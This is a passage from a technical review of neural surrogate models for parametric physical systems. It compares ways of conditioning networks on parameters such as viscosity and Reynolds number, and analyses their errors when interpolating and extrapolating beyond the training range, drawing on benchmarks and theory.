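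The encoding relies on the network being able to learn the effect of each term in one equation and combine it with terms learned in another. The training equations included u u_x with a negative coefficient on u_xx, which injects energy, and a positive coefficient on u_xx without u u_x. Burgers' equation combines u u_x with a positive coefficient on u_xx, so it tests a new combination, similar to a corner test. All four surrogates gave stable rollouts on Burgers' equation without having been trained on it. The method requires knowing the equation, and the vector has no entry for an eighth kind of term.

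### Leaving the value out

A surrogate without p can take several past states as input:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), x(t−1), …)

A network given only the current state cannot forecast correctly at every parameter value. As Li and colleagues prove, the same state has different futures at different parameter values, but a function returns only one output for each input. Two consecutive states are sometimes enough to determine the parameter. In the logistic map, r = x(t+1) / [x(t)(1 − x(t))], so they give r exactly unless x(t) is 0 or 1.

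Li and colleagues argue that inferring the parameter from past states is ill-posed in general, because the states may not determine it. In a smooth flow, for example, viscosity changes the state so little in one step that a small error can hide its effect. Inference is harder during rollouts because, after the first few steps, the past states are the network's own predictions. If these are slightly too smooth, they imply too high a viscosity, which can make the next prediction smoother still.

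Inferring the parameter from a sequence of states is still useful when nobody has measured it. An extra channel, a parameter token, a reservoir's parameter input, FiLM, a hypernetwork and an equation encoding all normally need the value at test time. A learned l doesn't, because users can fit it to a few recorded states of the new system. Extrapolation is still a problem for inference, because a parameter beyond the training range produces sequences of states unlike those in training.

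### How normalisation changes the input

Networks usually train best when their inputs are around 1 in size, so designers rescale p. A common method subtracts the mean of the training values and divides by their standard deviation. If training viscosities are spread evenly from 0.001 to 0.004, the rescaled values run from −1.7 to 1.7. A test viscosity of 0.008 becomes 6.4. If a FiLM layer has learned to scale some channel by 1 + 0.4p, where p is the rescaled value, the scale runs from 0.3 to 1.7 in training but reaches 3.5 at the test viscosity. Later layers then receive larger numbers than any they received in training.

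Computing the mean and standard deviation from the test data would remove the large number but give the network a false viscosity. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* takes its statistics for the Lorenz system from the training data only. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector of hidden values to a standard size, also limits large numbers. However, as p contributes more to that vector, the rescaling shrinks the state's contribution.

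The opposite problem arises at the low end of a wide range. *Loss-Conditional PINNs for Parametric PDE Families* (2026) maps its parameter to the interval from −1 to 1. When viscosities from 0.00001 to 0.01 are mapped this way on a raw scale, 0.00001 becomes −1 and 0.0001 becomes −0.98, although the two flows differ greatly. All viscosities between 0 and 0.00001 fall between −1.002 and −1, so a network would receive almost the same input for all of them. On a logarithmic scale, 0.0001 becomes −0.33, and an unseen viscosity of 0.000001 becomes −1.67.

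### Comparisons under one protocol

Li and colleagues compared several mechanisms for supplying the parameter value to transformers of the same depth and width. They measured the squared error of a rollout divided by the variance of the true field, so always predicting the average scores 1. For the Navier-Stokes equations, they trained at 101 Reynolds numbers from 500 to 1,000 and tested at 501 values in the same range, with rollouts of 50 steps. For Burgers' equation, they trained at viscosities from 0.0005 to 0.05 but tested at 0.01 to 1. About 96% of the test values were above the training range, so the Burgers results mostly measure extrapolation towards smoother flows.

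| Conditioning | Navier-Stokes | Burgers |
|---|---|---|
| No parameter, 2 past states | 0.011 | 0.094 |
| No parameter, 5 past states | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| No parameter, 10 past states | 0.064 | 0.084 |
| Extra channel | 0.077 | 0.042 |
| CAPE | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| Kernel chosen by p | 0.00005 | 0.003 |

On Burgers' equation, CAPE's error was a third of the error from supplying the parameter as an extra channel. On the Navier-Stokes equations, a transformer given two past states and no parameter did better than both methods.

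They also fed the Reynolds number into the transformer in eight other ways: FiLM, an added embedding, concatenation followed by a linear layer, and a separate token, each used either once at the input or before every attention layer. Conditioning before every layer helped for three of the four methods. It cut the error from 0.185 to 0.043 for FiLM and from 0.202 to 0.037 for the token, and concatenation went from diverging to an error of 0.011, the lowest of the eight. The error for the added embedding rose from 0.028 to 0.122.

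The gap between these results and those of the network that chooses a kernel is surprisingly large. That network's error was 0.037 with one kernel and 0.00006 with two. Li and colleagues suggest that kernels can specialise because the Reynolds number varies so little. But a single kernel should also cope well with a narrow range, so the other networks may have trained poorly. If so, their ranking reflects ease of training as much as the merits of each mechanism.

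Göbel and Cheng compared a shared forecaster that takes the parameter p as an extra input with two methods that generate the network's weights from p, JEPAWG and PHLieNet. They tested all three at held-out values inside the training range. On the Lorenz system, forecasts lasted about the same time with the shared forecaster (20.6 time units) as with JEPAWG and PHLieNet (both 20.2). Forecasts from JEPAWG and PHLieNet lasted longer on the Rössler system (47.4 and 50.2, against 42.1) and on the Brusselator, a model of a chemical reaction (25.4 and 27.3, against 17.4). On a discrete map, the shared forecaster's forecasts lasted longest on average, at 856 steps against 772 and 650.

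*Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026) compared four ways of conditioning the networks that represent a robot's energy, training each version three times. It tested extrapolation with payloads heavier or lighter than those in training. Inside the training range, the average errors were all between 4.3 and 4.9 cm. Outside it, FiLM had the lowest error, 6.8 cm, and a more flexible hypernetwork that altered how hidden units mix had the highest, 11.8 cm. FiLM also added the most weights, 61,000 compared with 12,000 to 49,000 for the alternatives, so its advantage may be partly due to its size.

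Two other comparisons favour scaling over concatenation, though neither isolates its effect on rollouts at unseen parameter values. In *Learnable Splines for Unstructured Neural Operators* (2026), replacing concatenation with attention to parameter tokens reduced one transformer's error only from 0.0458 to 0.0438, while FiLM compared well with both. *Loss-Conditional PINNs for Parametric PDE Families* uses networks that output the solution directly at each point in space and time, so their errors cannot build up over a rollout. In that paper, FiLM with a different optimiser had about a tenth of concatenation's error when the parameter changed the equation itself, but concatenation was more stable when the parameter only changed the balance between terms of the training objective.

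## What do interpolation and extrapolation tests find?

Tests outside the training range have given very different results, from almost no loss of accuracy to forecasts worse than predicting zero everywhere. Accuracy is often better, but not always, when the test value falls in a gap between training values. The error depends most on the equation, but also on how far the test value lies from the training data and whether the parameter is raised or lowered.

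### Gap and edge tests at equal distances

Kohl and colleagues tested both interpolation and extrapolation in one benchmark. They trained 13 networks of similar size on simulated flow past a cylinder, including U-Nets, Fourier neural operators, transformers and a diffusion model. Each network was given the flow state and the Reynolds or Mach number, then forecast 60 steps using its own predictions as input.

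The first flow is a wake, in which vortices break away from alternate sides of the cylinder. Training covered Reynolds numbers from 200 to 900, and the tests used 100 to 180 and 920 to 1,000. The second flow is transonic, fast enough for shock waves to start forming. Training covered Mach numbers from 0.53 to 0.63 and from 0.69 to 0.90, and the tests used 0.66 to 0.68, in the gap, and 0.50 to 0.52, below the range. The table gives the mean squared errors of five networks, in units of 0.00001 for the wake and 0.001 for the transonic flow.

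| Network | Wake, below range | Wake, above range | Transonic, below range | Transonic, in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 17 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| U-Net, one-step training | 10 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| U-Net, eight-step training | 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Fourier neural operator | 28 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Transformer | 15 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 6.2 |

The results do not clearly show that the gap is the easier of the two transonic tests, although it has training data on both sides. The diffusion model's error was 0.0027 in the gap and 0.0023 below the training range. The standard deviations across flows, training runs and random samples were 0.0021 and 0.0014, so the difference is too small to rank the two tests. Of the 13 networks, eight had a higher error in the gap, four had a lower one and one had the same error. Kohl and colleagues also scored the forecasts with LSiM, a learned measure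 of how similar two simulated fields are. On that measure, eight networks did better in the gap, four did worse and the diffusion model tied.

One reason is that the Mach numbers in the test below the range lie only 0.01 to 0.03 from the nearest training value, as do those in the gap test. A network hardly has to extrapolate at that distance, because the flow at Mach 0.51 closely resembles the flow at 0.53.

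The flow in the gap is also harder to forecast because shock waves play a larger part at higher Mach numbers. On the benchmark's web page, Kohl, Chen and Thuerey point out that at Mach 0.64 the shocks interact with the flow and make it chaotic rather than simply oscillatory. The edge test therefore uses calmer flow, which may offset the lack of training data on one side.

The two errors are not strictly comparable either, because mean squared error depends on how strongly a flow fluctuates. If a forecast of a chaotic flow has the right statistics but has drifted out of step with the true flow, its expected squared error at each point is twice the variance of the true field there. If that variance is 20% higher at Mach 0.67 than at 0.51, such a forecast has a 20% higher error at 0.67. The comparison also has no test at the training Mach numbers, so it cannot separate the error due to an unseen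 Mach number from the error the network would make anyway.

That missing test matters most in the longer forecasts. Kohl and colleagues ran the networks for 240 steps at Mach 0.64 to 0.65, just inside the gap. Most networks trained on single steps drifted into a steady average flow with no vortices. Mean squared error penalizes this failure lightly, because a forecast of the average flow has an error equal to the variance, half that of a realistic forecast with the wrong timing. The U-Net with eight-step training and the diffusion model kept producing vortices. The collapse may have little to do with the unseen Mach number, since one-step training does not teach a network to handle its own errors, whatever the parameter value.

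Networks trained to withstand their own errors mostly stayed stable in very long forecasts slightly outside their training range. Kohl and colleagues ran the three most stable methods for 200,000 steps on wakes above the training range and on transonic flows below it. All three remained stable and statistically accurate on the wakes. On the transonic flows, the diffusion model and the U-Net with eight-step training stayed stable in every run, while the forecast from one training run of the U-Net trained with noisy inputs diverged. The benchmark dates from 2023, but when a journal accepted the study in 2026, the researchers wrote that its main conclusions still held, including that diffusion models and networks trained on rollouts can both stay stable.

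### Below the range and above it

The direction of extrapolation had a clearer effect in the wake tests. The two tests use Reynolds numbers 20 to 100 below and above the training range, and all 13 networks had a higher error on the low side. The error there was about 20 times higher for the diffusion model and 40 times higher for the U-Net with eight-step training. Every network also had a higher LSiM error on the low side.

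Flows at low Reynolds numbers are harder to predict here despite being smoother, partly because a Reynolds number of 100 is half the lowest training value, whereas 1,000 is only 11% above the highest. Another reason is that the rate at which a cylinder sheds vortices, scaled by flow speed and cylinder diameter, rises quickly with the Reynolds number near 100 and changes much more slowly towards 1,000. A network that gets this rate slightly wrong drifts out of step with the true wake, and its squared error grows.

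The low test does not cross a bifurcation. A cylinder wake starts to shed vortices at a Reynolds number of about 47, so the flow at 100 is still periodic, like the flow at 200. The errors were also small in absolute terms. The diffusion model's error on the low test was 0.00017, less than a tenth of its error on either transonic test.

Kohl and colleagues added a test in which the Reynolds number rises smoothly from 200 to 900 during a single 250-step run. Every value lies inside the training range, but each training run had a fixed Reynolds number. All the networks kept a high correlation with the solver, although it fell faster for the U-Net with one-step training and one of the convolutional networks. In this simple flow, training at fixed Reynolds numbers was enough for the networks to follow a changing one.

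### Comparison with a straight line

A surrogate's error alone does not show whether it was worth training. A useful check is to compare it with the error of a much simpler method that uses the same simulations.

Poels, Derks and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for a fusion experiment in *Fast Dynamic 1D Simulation of Divertor Plasmas with Neural PDE Surrogates*. The divertor is the part of the machine that receives the heat and particles escaping from the hot plasma, and operators need fast forecasts to keep it from overheating. The DIV1D solver computes the plasma's density, velocity and temperature, and the density of neutral gas, along a five-metre line that ends at the wall. The surrogate, DIV1D-NN, computes 2 milliseconds of plasma behaviour in about 0.63 milliseconds, several orders of magnitude faster than the solver.

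The main dataset combines five values of incoming heat flux, from 10 to 30 megawatts per square metre, with five carbon concentrations, from 1% to 5%. Each pair is simulated with the plasma density rising and falling at seven rates, which gives 5 × 5 × 7 × 2 = 350 simulations. The simulations last 4 to 400 milliseconds, so with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds a surrogate must cover 40 to 4,000 steps.

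Poels and colleagues tested parameter interpolation and extrapolation and compared the surrogate with linear interpolation between known solutions. When extrapolating, the linear method sometimes did better than the surrogate. A linear method can extrapolate by, for example, estimating the solution at a heat flux of 30 as twice the solution at 25 minus the solution at 20.

The linear method has an advantage in long forecasts because it combines whole solutions computed by the solver. It never feeds a prediction back in, so its errors do not build up from step to step. It works well if the solution changes smoothly with the parameter, which is likely over small parameter changes. A surrogate that is less accurate than the linear method has captured the effect of the parameter less well than a straight line would.

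The linear method is much less flexible, however, because it needs known solutions that share the same density ramp, while a surrogate can forecast a ramp that no simulation has covered. It also fails across a bifurcation. In the DIV1D simulations, the temperature at the wall can switch between two states as the density changes. Averaging a hot and a cold solution gives a lukewarm one, which may not occur at any parameter value. A surrogate that computes each state from the previous one can, in principle, reproduce the switch. Linear interpolation is therefore a reasonable alternative at short distances within one regime, but not for forecasts that cross between regimes.

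### Error as a function of distance

Zhu and colleagues varied one coefficient at a time, within and beyond its training range, and plotted the rollout error against its value. A test at only one or two parameter values cannot show where accuracy starts to fall.

Extrapolation tests on two of the training equations varied one coefficient in each beyond its training range. In the Korteweg-de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, this was the coefficient of the dispersion term, which makes waves of different lengths travel at different speeds. Training covered values from −20 to −7. In the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic ripples, it was the coefficient of the term that damps the finest ripples, and training covered −27 to −12. For both equations, the four networks that received the coefficients kept a low error well outside these ranges. The comparison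 networks, each trained at a single coefficient value, had much higher errors.

The comparison networks were much smaller and had no input for the coefficient, so their failure at other values is unsurprising. That failure is weak evidence of how the four larger networks would compare with an equally large network trained on one equation.

Zhu and colleagues also made the curves look flatter by taking the geometric mean of the error over the first 100 steps, which gives great weight to small early errors. Suppose the error grows exponentially from 0.0001 at the first step to 1 at the last. The geometric mean is 0.01, while the ordinary mean is about 0.11. A forecast can therefore end up as bad as predicting zeros and still have a low average on the plot.

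Two other details make the result more convincing. An automated system developed the four networks by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the code. It scored them only on coefficient values inside the training ranges, so the search could not favour networks that happened to extrapolate well. The rollouts also lasted 200 steps, four times as long as the training runs.

The lowest errors came from a network that corrects a fast, coarse numerical solver. The solver uses the true coefficient at every step, so part of each forecast follows the right equation no matter how far the coefficient lies outside the training range. This result shows that keeping a solver in the loop helps, but it is weaker evidence that a network can extrapolate by itself.

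Error doesn't always rise steadily with distance from the training range. In *PDE-JEPA*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster on two-dimensional flows with viscosities from 0.001 to 0.01 and tested one version in two bands below that range. The table shows errors in the compressed states that the forecaster works on.

| Viscosity | One-step error | Average rollout error | Error at the last step |
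|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 (training range) | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.077 | 0.136 |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.027 | 0.096 | 0.170 |

The one-step error rose almost tenfold in the first band and by only a third more in the second, although the second band lies much farther from the training data on a logarithmic scale. A flow with a viscosity of 0.0001 already loses very little energy to friction during a short run, so reducing the viscosity further changes it less. The raw distance from the training range also hardly grows, from 0.0009 at a viscosity of 0.0001 to 0.00099 at 0.00001.

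The wake results support the opposite conclusion, because the two tests were at equal raw distances and the one with the larger ratio had the larger error. Neither raw distance nor ratio is the right scale for every system. A better measure is how much the true flow changes between the training and test values.

### Five systems tested outside their ranges

Tan and colleagues also compared their forecaster with other surrogates on several equations, and accuracy varied widely even inside the training range. The tests used new starting states and, for most systems, new parameter values drawn from the same ranges as the 1,200 training settings. The average relative L2 error of a Fourier neural operator over a rollout was 0.037 on a one-dimensional equation with three coefficients, but 0.99 on damped two-dimensional waves. The wave data cover the parameter range densely, with 1,200 pairs of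 wave speed and damping taken from a 100 by 100 grid, so the high error comes more from the difficulty of forecasting these waves than from a lack of nearby training values.

Five of the systems also had tests outside the training range. For four of them, the table shows the error inside the range, then the error outside it. Poseidon is a transformer pretrained on simulations of many equations, and LNS is a network that compresses each state and forecasts the compressed version. Unisolver is the transformer from Zhou and colleagues that takes the equation's parameters as input.

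| System | Test values | Fourier neural operator | Unisolver | Poseidon | LNS | PDE-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation with three coefficients | one coefficient 7% to 76% above the range | 0.037 → diverged | 0.009 → 0.038 | 0.014 → 0.146 | 0.014 → 0.167 | 0.007 → 0.008 |
| Gray-Scott reaction | one coefficient up to 4% above, one up to 3% below | 0.055 → 0.192 | 0.032 → 0.164 | 0.054 → 0.083 | 0.073 → 0.146 | 0.028 → 0.033 |
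| Damped waves | speed up to 10% above, damping up to 20% above | 0.99 → diverged | 0.40 → 1.00 | 0.42 → 1.51 | 0.35 → 0.61 | 0.11 → 0.16 |
| Undriven flow | viscosity 10 to 100 times below | 0.14 → 0.45 | 0.10 → 0.92 | 0.07 → 0.67 | 0.06 → 0.48 | 0.03 → 0.29 |

Most of the surrogates extrapolated poorly on the damped waves. Of the 11 existing methods in the full comparison, six had a relative error above 1 outside the training range, which is worse than forecasting zeros everywhere. Two more diverged, and three stayed below 1. This happened even though the wave speed was at most 10% above its training maximum, a much smaller step than in the viscosity test.

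A simple calculation shows how a small error in speed can do so much damage. If a forecast has a wave of the right shape, but shifted by a fraction f of its wavelength, its relative L2 error is

2 |sin(πf)|

The error reaches 1 when the forecast lags by one sixth of a wavelength. Suppose the true speed is 550 and the surrogate moves waves at 500, the fastest speed in training. The forecast falls behind by 9% of the distance travelled, so the error reaches 1 before the wave has travelled two wavelengths. At a lag of half a wavelength, peaks sit where troughs should be and the error is 2. A forecast that looks plausible can therefore have an error above 1.

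Some methods had small errors on the three-coefficient equation, even though its test values exceeded the training range by the largest proportion. Its first coefficient multiplies u² and was between 0 and 1 in training, so the training data ranged from systems where this term was nearly absent to systems with a coefficient of 1. Unisolver's error rose about fourfold but stayed below 4%. The errors of Poseidon and LNS rose more than tenfold, and three other methods diverged, so the choice of network made a large difference here.

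The Gray-Scott system models two chemicals that react and spread, forming patterns such as spots or stripes. Unisolver's error rose fivefold when the system's two coefficients were only 3% to 4% outside their training ranges. Small changes in either coefficient can change which pattern forms, so a few percent can be a large shift for this system.

PDE-JEPA had the lowest error on all the tests outside the range. Tan and colleagues designed it for extrapolation by making its rate of change linear in the parameters. Its error rose by less than 40% outside the range on three of the systems in the table, but it rose eightfold, from 0.035 to 0.288, on the undriven flow, where friction was much lower than any in training.

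In the undriven flow, the direction of extrapolation also affects how errors grow, because viscosity smooths forecast errors as well as the flow. Tan and colleagues tested the same version of the forecaster as in the table of viscosity bands by adding a small disturbance to the starting state and measuring its size after 29 steps. The median disturbance grew 1.3-fold in the training range, 8.8-fold in the band just below it and 15.5-fold in the lowest band. Lower viscosity therefore brings larger errors at each step and less damping of earlier errors.

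The results for the fifth system, a stirred flow, are harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues took its parameter values from Zhou and colleagues, with training viscosities of 0.00001, 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001. The test set labelled out-of-range contains 900 runs at viscosities between these values and 510 above them, and Tan and colleagues report a single viscosity error for both groups. PDE-JEPA's error was 0.011, Unisolver's was 0.037, and another method's was 1.5. Most of the runs test interpolation, so these differences in error can't be attributed to extrapolation.

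### The same shifts on different equations

The comparisons so far use different networks and different amounts of data for each system, whereas *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (Shikhman, 2026) uses a common protocol. Shikhman trained 50 networks for each combination of three kinds of network and five equations, 750 in total. The three kinds are a Fourier neural operator, a DeepONet, which processes the input function and the query location in separate subnetworks, and a convolutional neural operator, which applies local filters at several scales.

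Shikhman then tested each network, without further training, on several kinds of shift, including parameter values beyond the training range, new boundary conditions, finer or coarser grids, added noise and longer rollouts. Shikhman summarised each result as a degradation factor, the worst error across the shifted tests divided by the error on the ordinary test set. This ratio can be small simply because the ordinary error is high.

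The table gives average factors for the parameter shifts and, for the two equations with both tests, for longer rollouts.

| Equation and shift | Fourier neural operator | DeepONet | Convolutional neural operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear Schrödinger, stronger nonlinearity | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Black-Scholes, higher volatility | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Poisson, rougher coefficients | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
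| Navier-Stokes, lower viscosity | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger, longer rollout | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Navier-Stokes, longer rollout | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The main cause of error differed between the two equations at the centre of the comparison. For the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, which describes waves such as light pulses in a fibre, it was the parameter shift, and a longer rollout added little. For the Navier-Stokes equations, the viscosity shift raised the error by 3% to 6%, while a longer rollout more than tripled it. The three networks work in very different ways, so the contrast probably comes from the equations or the sizes of the shifts.

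The Schrödinger equation shows why a parameter can have a strong effect. Its parameter κ sets how strongly a wave acts on itself. For a uniform wave of height A, the phase turns by κA²t in time t. If the true κ is 0.5 higher than the value the network effectively uses, then at A = 1 and t = 1 the phase is wrong by 0.5 radians, and nothing in the equation corrects it afterwards. The formula used for the lagging wave gives a relative error of 2 sin(0.25), or about 0.49.

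Viscosity acts much more gently over a short time. A wave component with wavenumber k shrinks by a factor e^(−νk²t), where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. With four wavelengths across a domain of length 1, the component keeps 94% of its height after a time of 0.1 when the viscosity is 0.001, and 97% when it is 0.0005. A network that applied the decay for 0.001 when the viscosity was 0.0005 would be off by only about 3%, which a surrogate's ordinary error can easily hide.

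Shikhman's Navier-Stokes result does not show that the networks learned the effect of viscosity, because a network that ignored viscosity could score nearly as well if the shift was small. Shikhman does not say how far the parameters moved beyond the training range, so the factors cannot be used to work out how far they can safely move. For the Fourier neural operator, the 95% confidence interval of the viscosity factor runs from 0.99 to 1.07, which includes 1, or no loss. Tan and colleagues moved the viscosity by a factor of 10 to 100 and found errors several times higher. The two results are compatible if a small shift in viscosity has a slight effect and a large shift has a substantial one.

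The Fourier neural operator had the lowest error on the ordinary test set for all five equations, but the highest degradation factor for every parameter shift except the one on the Navier-Stokes equations. This is partly because the same added error produces a larger ratio when the starting error is small. A network whose very low error grows by a factor of 3.9 can still forecast better than one whose higher error grows by a factor of 2.2.

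An unfamiliar starting function sometimes raised the error more than an unfamiliar parameter, even for equations where the parameter mattered. The Black-Scholes equation gives the price of a financial option, and its solution starts from the option's payoff at expiry. Changing the type of payoff raised the error 6-fold for the Fourier neural operator and 12-fold for the convolutional neural operator, while higher volatility, a parameter of the equation, raised it about 2-fold and 1.4-fold.

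### Distance, direction and equation

These results fit together if distance means the change in the system's behaviour and not the change in the number. Suppose a surrogate has learned the rule F exactly at the nearest training value, p0, and simply keeps using it at a new value p. Its one-step error is

F(x, p) − F(x, p0) ≈ (p − p0) ∂F/∂p

where ∂F/∂p is the rate at which the next state changes with the parameter. The error depends on both factors. In a transonic flow, a step of 0.02 in Mach number is short enough to make the product small. For a fast wave, a 10% change in speed is also a small step, but the derivative is large. For a slowly decaying flow, a viscosity shift can be large in proportion and still barely change the next state.

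A surrogate that has learned something about the effect of p should do better than this, but one that continues a wrong trend can do worse. Poseidon's forecasts of the damped waves were worse than a forecast of zeros, and so were Takamoto and colleagues' advection forecasts at speeds above those used in training.

How quickly a flow changes with its parameter also depends on the direction of extrapolation. A cylinder wake changes more between Reynolds numbers 200 and 100 than between 900 and 1,000. Forecasts can fail even when the flow becomes smoother. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a Fourier neural operator's error rose sharply above the highest training viscosity, where damping was stronger than in any training example. Lower viscosity creates a different problem because fine structures and errors last longer.

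How an error changes after the first step depends on the equation. An error in the speed or phase of a wave keeps growing, because the forecast moves at the wrong rate at every step. An error in the height of a strongly damped component fades with the component. In a chaotic flow, any error eventually grows to the size of the fluctuations, whatever the parameter value, so a long rollout measures the network's general stability as much as its response to the parameter, as in the Navier-Stokes tests.

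How much each factor matters is still uncertain. Kohl and colleagues matched the distances of their gap and edge tests but used different flows for the two. Tan and colleagues varied the distance for one flow, but only towards lower viscosity. Shikhman held the protocol fixed across equations but did not state the distances. The evidence is strongest for the equation's influence, because three very different networks in Shikhman's tests all handled a parameter shift far worse in the Schrödinger equation than in the Navier-Stokes equations. The evidence on direction comes mainly from the cylinder wake and a few viscosity tests, in which the ratio between test and training values often changed along with the direction.

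## Why does what is learned about the parameter fail outside the training range?

Training data constrain a surrogate only at the parameter values they contain. If a surrogate f(x, p) fits the data, adding a function of p that is zero at every training value and large elsewhere gives another surrogate that fits equally well but makes different forecasts at unseen values. The forecast at a new p therefore depends on the surrogate's structure and training method as well as on the data.

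### Extending a straight line

The easiest case to work out is a system whose next state is affine in the parameter, meaning that it follows a straight line as p changes:

F(x, p) = a(x) + p b(x)

The logistic map has this form, with a(x) = 0 and b(x) = x(1 − x). Two points determine a line, so the next states at p1 and p2 fix the next state at every other p:

F(x, p) = [(p2 − p) F(x, p1) + (p − p1) F(x, p2)] / (p2 − p1)

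Suppose a surrogate's one-step error is at most e at both p1 and p2, and it follows the straight line through its own two predictions. Between p1 and p2, both weights in the formula are positive and add up to 1. The forecast's error is then an average of the two errors, so it is at most e. Beyond p2, the weight on F(x, p1) is negative. The weights still add up to 1, but their sizes add up to more, and the errors reinforce each other if they have opposite signs. The largest possible error is

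e (2p − p1 − p2) / (p2 − p1)

For the logistic map at x = 0.5, the true next values are 0.5 at r = 2 and 0.75 at r = 3. If a surrogate that is linear in r predicts 0.51 and 0.74, its prediction rises by 0.23 per unit of r. At r = 4 it predicts 0.97, but the true value is 1, so the error has grown from 0.01 to 0.03.

The formula is equivalent to e(1 + 2d/w), where d is the distance beyond the training range and w is the width of the range. A narrow training range is therefore costly:

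| Test value | Trained at 2 and 3 | Trained at 2.9 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1.2e | 3e |
| 3.5 | 2e | 11e |
| 4 | 3e | 21e |

Adding training values inside the range reduces the extrapolation error if the errors at those values are independent. If each error has standard deviation σ, a line fitted at parameter values 2 and 3 has an error at 4 with standard deviation 2.2σ. Fitting the line to 100 values spread evenly from 2 to 3 reduces this to 0.5σ. But a network's errors at neighbouring parameter values tend to be similar, so they cancel less than independent errors would.

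### What the straight line takes for granted

The bound holds only if the dynamics are affine in p. If F also contains a term c p², a line through the exact values at p1 and p2 is wrong by c(p − p1)(p − p2). With training values of 2 and 3, the size of this error is 0.25c at 2.5 and 2c at 4, which is eight times as large, even though the surrogate is exact at both training values. A network that can represent curves could learn the p² term, but a small error in its estimate of the curvature would also cause the largest errors outside the range.

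The bound also requires data on the same state x at both parameter values, because it compares F(x, p1) with F(x, p2). Suppose the training data for the logistic map contain only populations that have already settled, at growth rates between 2 and 3. Each population stays at 1 − 1/r, and at least three rules fit the data perfectly:

- the next value is r x(1 − x), which is the true rule
- the next value is x, so nothing ever changes
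- the next value is 1 − 1/r, whatever x is

At r = 3.5 and x = 0.3, these rules predict 0.735, 0.3 and 0.714. Adding more settled populations would not help distinguish the three rules, but recording populations as they approach the fixed point would, because the predictions differ there.

*Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) proves a related result for linear systems driven by an external input. The starting state and the input both limit what can be learned about the system from a trajectory. Even when the data leave part of the system undetermined, they determine its behaviour on the states the experiment can reach.

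The training data for the logistic-map transformer in *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* met both conditions, since the map is affine in the growth rate r and the starting populations were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 at every r. Fluid simulations rarely meet them as fully. Low-viscosity flows contain fine eddies that never form at high viscosity, so the data may not show how two viscosities act on the same eddy.

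A surrogate that has to infer the parameter from trajectories also needs to be trained on varied parameter values. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) gives conditions under which a model can recover, up to a fixed transformation, a hidden variable that distinguishes its training systems. One is that the variable differs enough across those systems.

### How standard networks continue beyond their data

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of hidden unit, outputs max(0, z) for input z. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a two-layer ReLU network becomes linear along any straight path away from the origin. The proof assumes a very wide network trained by gradient descent in very small steps. The gap between the network's slope and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance along the path. In experiments with ordinary networks,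 the predictions became almost perfectly linear just outside the training data.

These networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but they did extrapolate linear functions when the training data covered all directions from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was constant in training, or when some inputs always had the same sign. Both situations are common for system parameters. A surrogate trained at one viscosity receives a constant input, and raw viscosities are always positive. Subtracting the training mean makes some viscosity inputs negative, but it does not make the dynamics linear in the state.

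Even a system that is affine in p can be a problem for a ReLU network that receives p as an extra input. When p is large enough, it decides whether each hidden unit is on or off, whatever the state. The network then reduces to

A x + B p + c

which contains no product of p and x. Its slope in p is B for every state, whereas the slope of the logistic map is x(1 − x), which ranges from 0 to 0.25. FiLM layers can keep the product, but if the small network that computes their scales uses ReLU units, the scales also continue in straight lines beyond the training range.

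Other hidden units have different limits. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their hidden units resemble the target function. For example, a two-layer network with quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic function, but a four-layer one did not. According to *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020), neither ReLU nor tanh networks can extrapolate a periodic function. For a wave, the next value at a fixed point can be periodic in the wave speed. In Takamoto and colleagues' advection tests, a network trained at speeds up to 4 would have to continue this periodic pattern to forecast at speed 7.

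Some networks level off outside the training range instead of continuing a trend. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained until convergence. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the average output grow without limit as the inputs move away from the data, but a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for any training set. They also trained small ReLU networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. The networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the normalised ones soon flattened out.

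A bounded forecast can still be wrong, and on the straight line the flat continuation missed the true values. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that normalisation alone does not guarantee a bound. Some networks with normalisation layers minimise the training error but have unbounded outputs far from the data, so the guarantee depends on how training selects among the networks that fit.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. Normalisation layers may be one reason this differs from the linear continuation that Xu and colleagues found. With either behaviour, a surrogate's forecast at a new p has little to do with how the system actually responds.

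### Parameters that affect too many weights

Trede and colleagues analyse why surrogates fail beyond the training range when their weights vary linearly with l, which they call a feature, as W(l) = W_c + l W_v. They study recurrent networks, which map each state to the next, and neural ODEs, which output the rate of change and leave the time-stepping to a numerical solver. They identify three ways such networks differ from typical physical systems.

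One difference is that a physical parameter usually acts through a few specific terms, while a change in l can alter every weight. In the Lorenz system, the equation for the second variable is

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

The parameter ρ appears in only one of the nine entries of the Jacobian. Training determines the part of W_v that matches this entry, but can leave small unwanted values in the rest. Trede and colleagues show that, even if the network has learned that part perfectly, these values cause an error in the Jacobian that grows in proportion to p.

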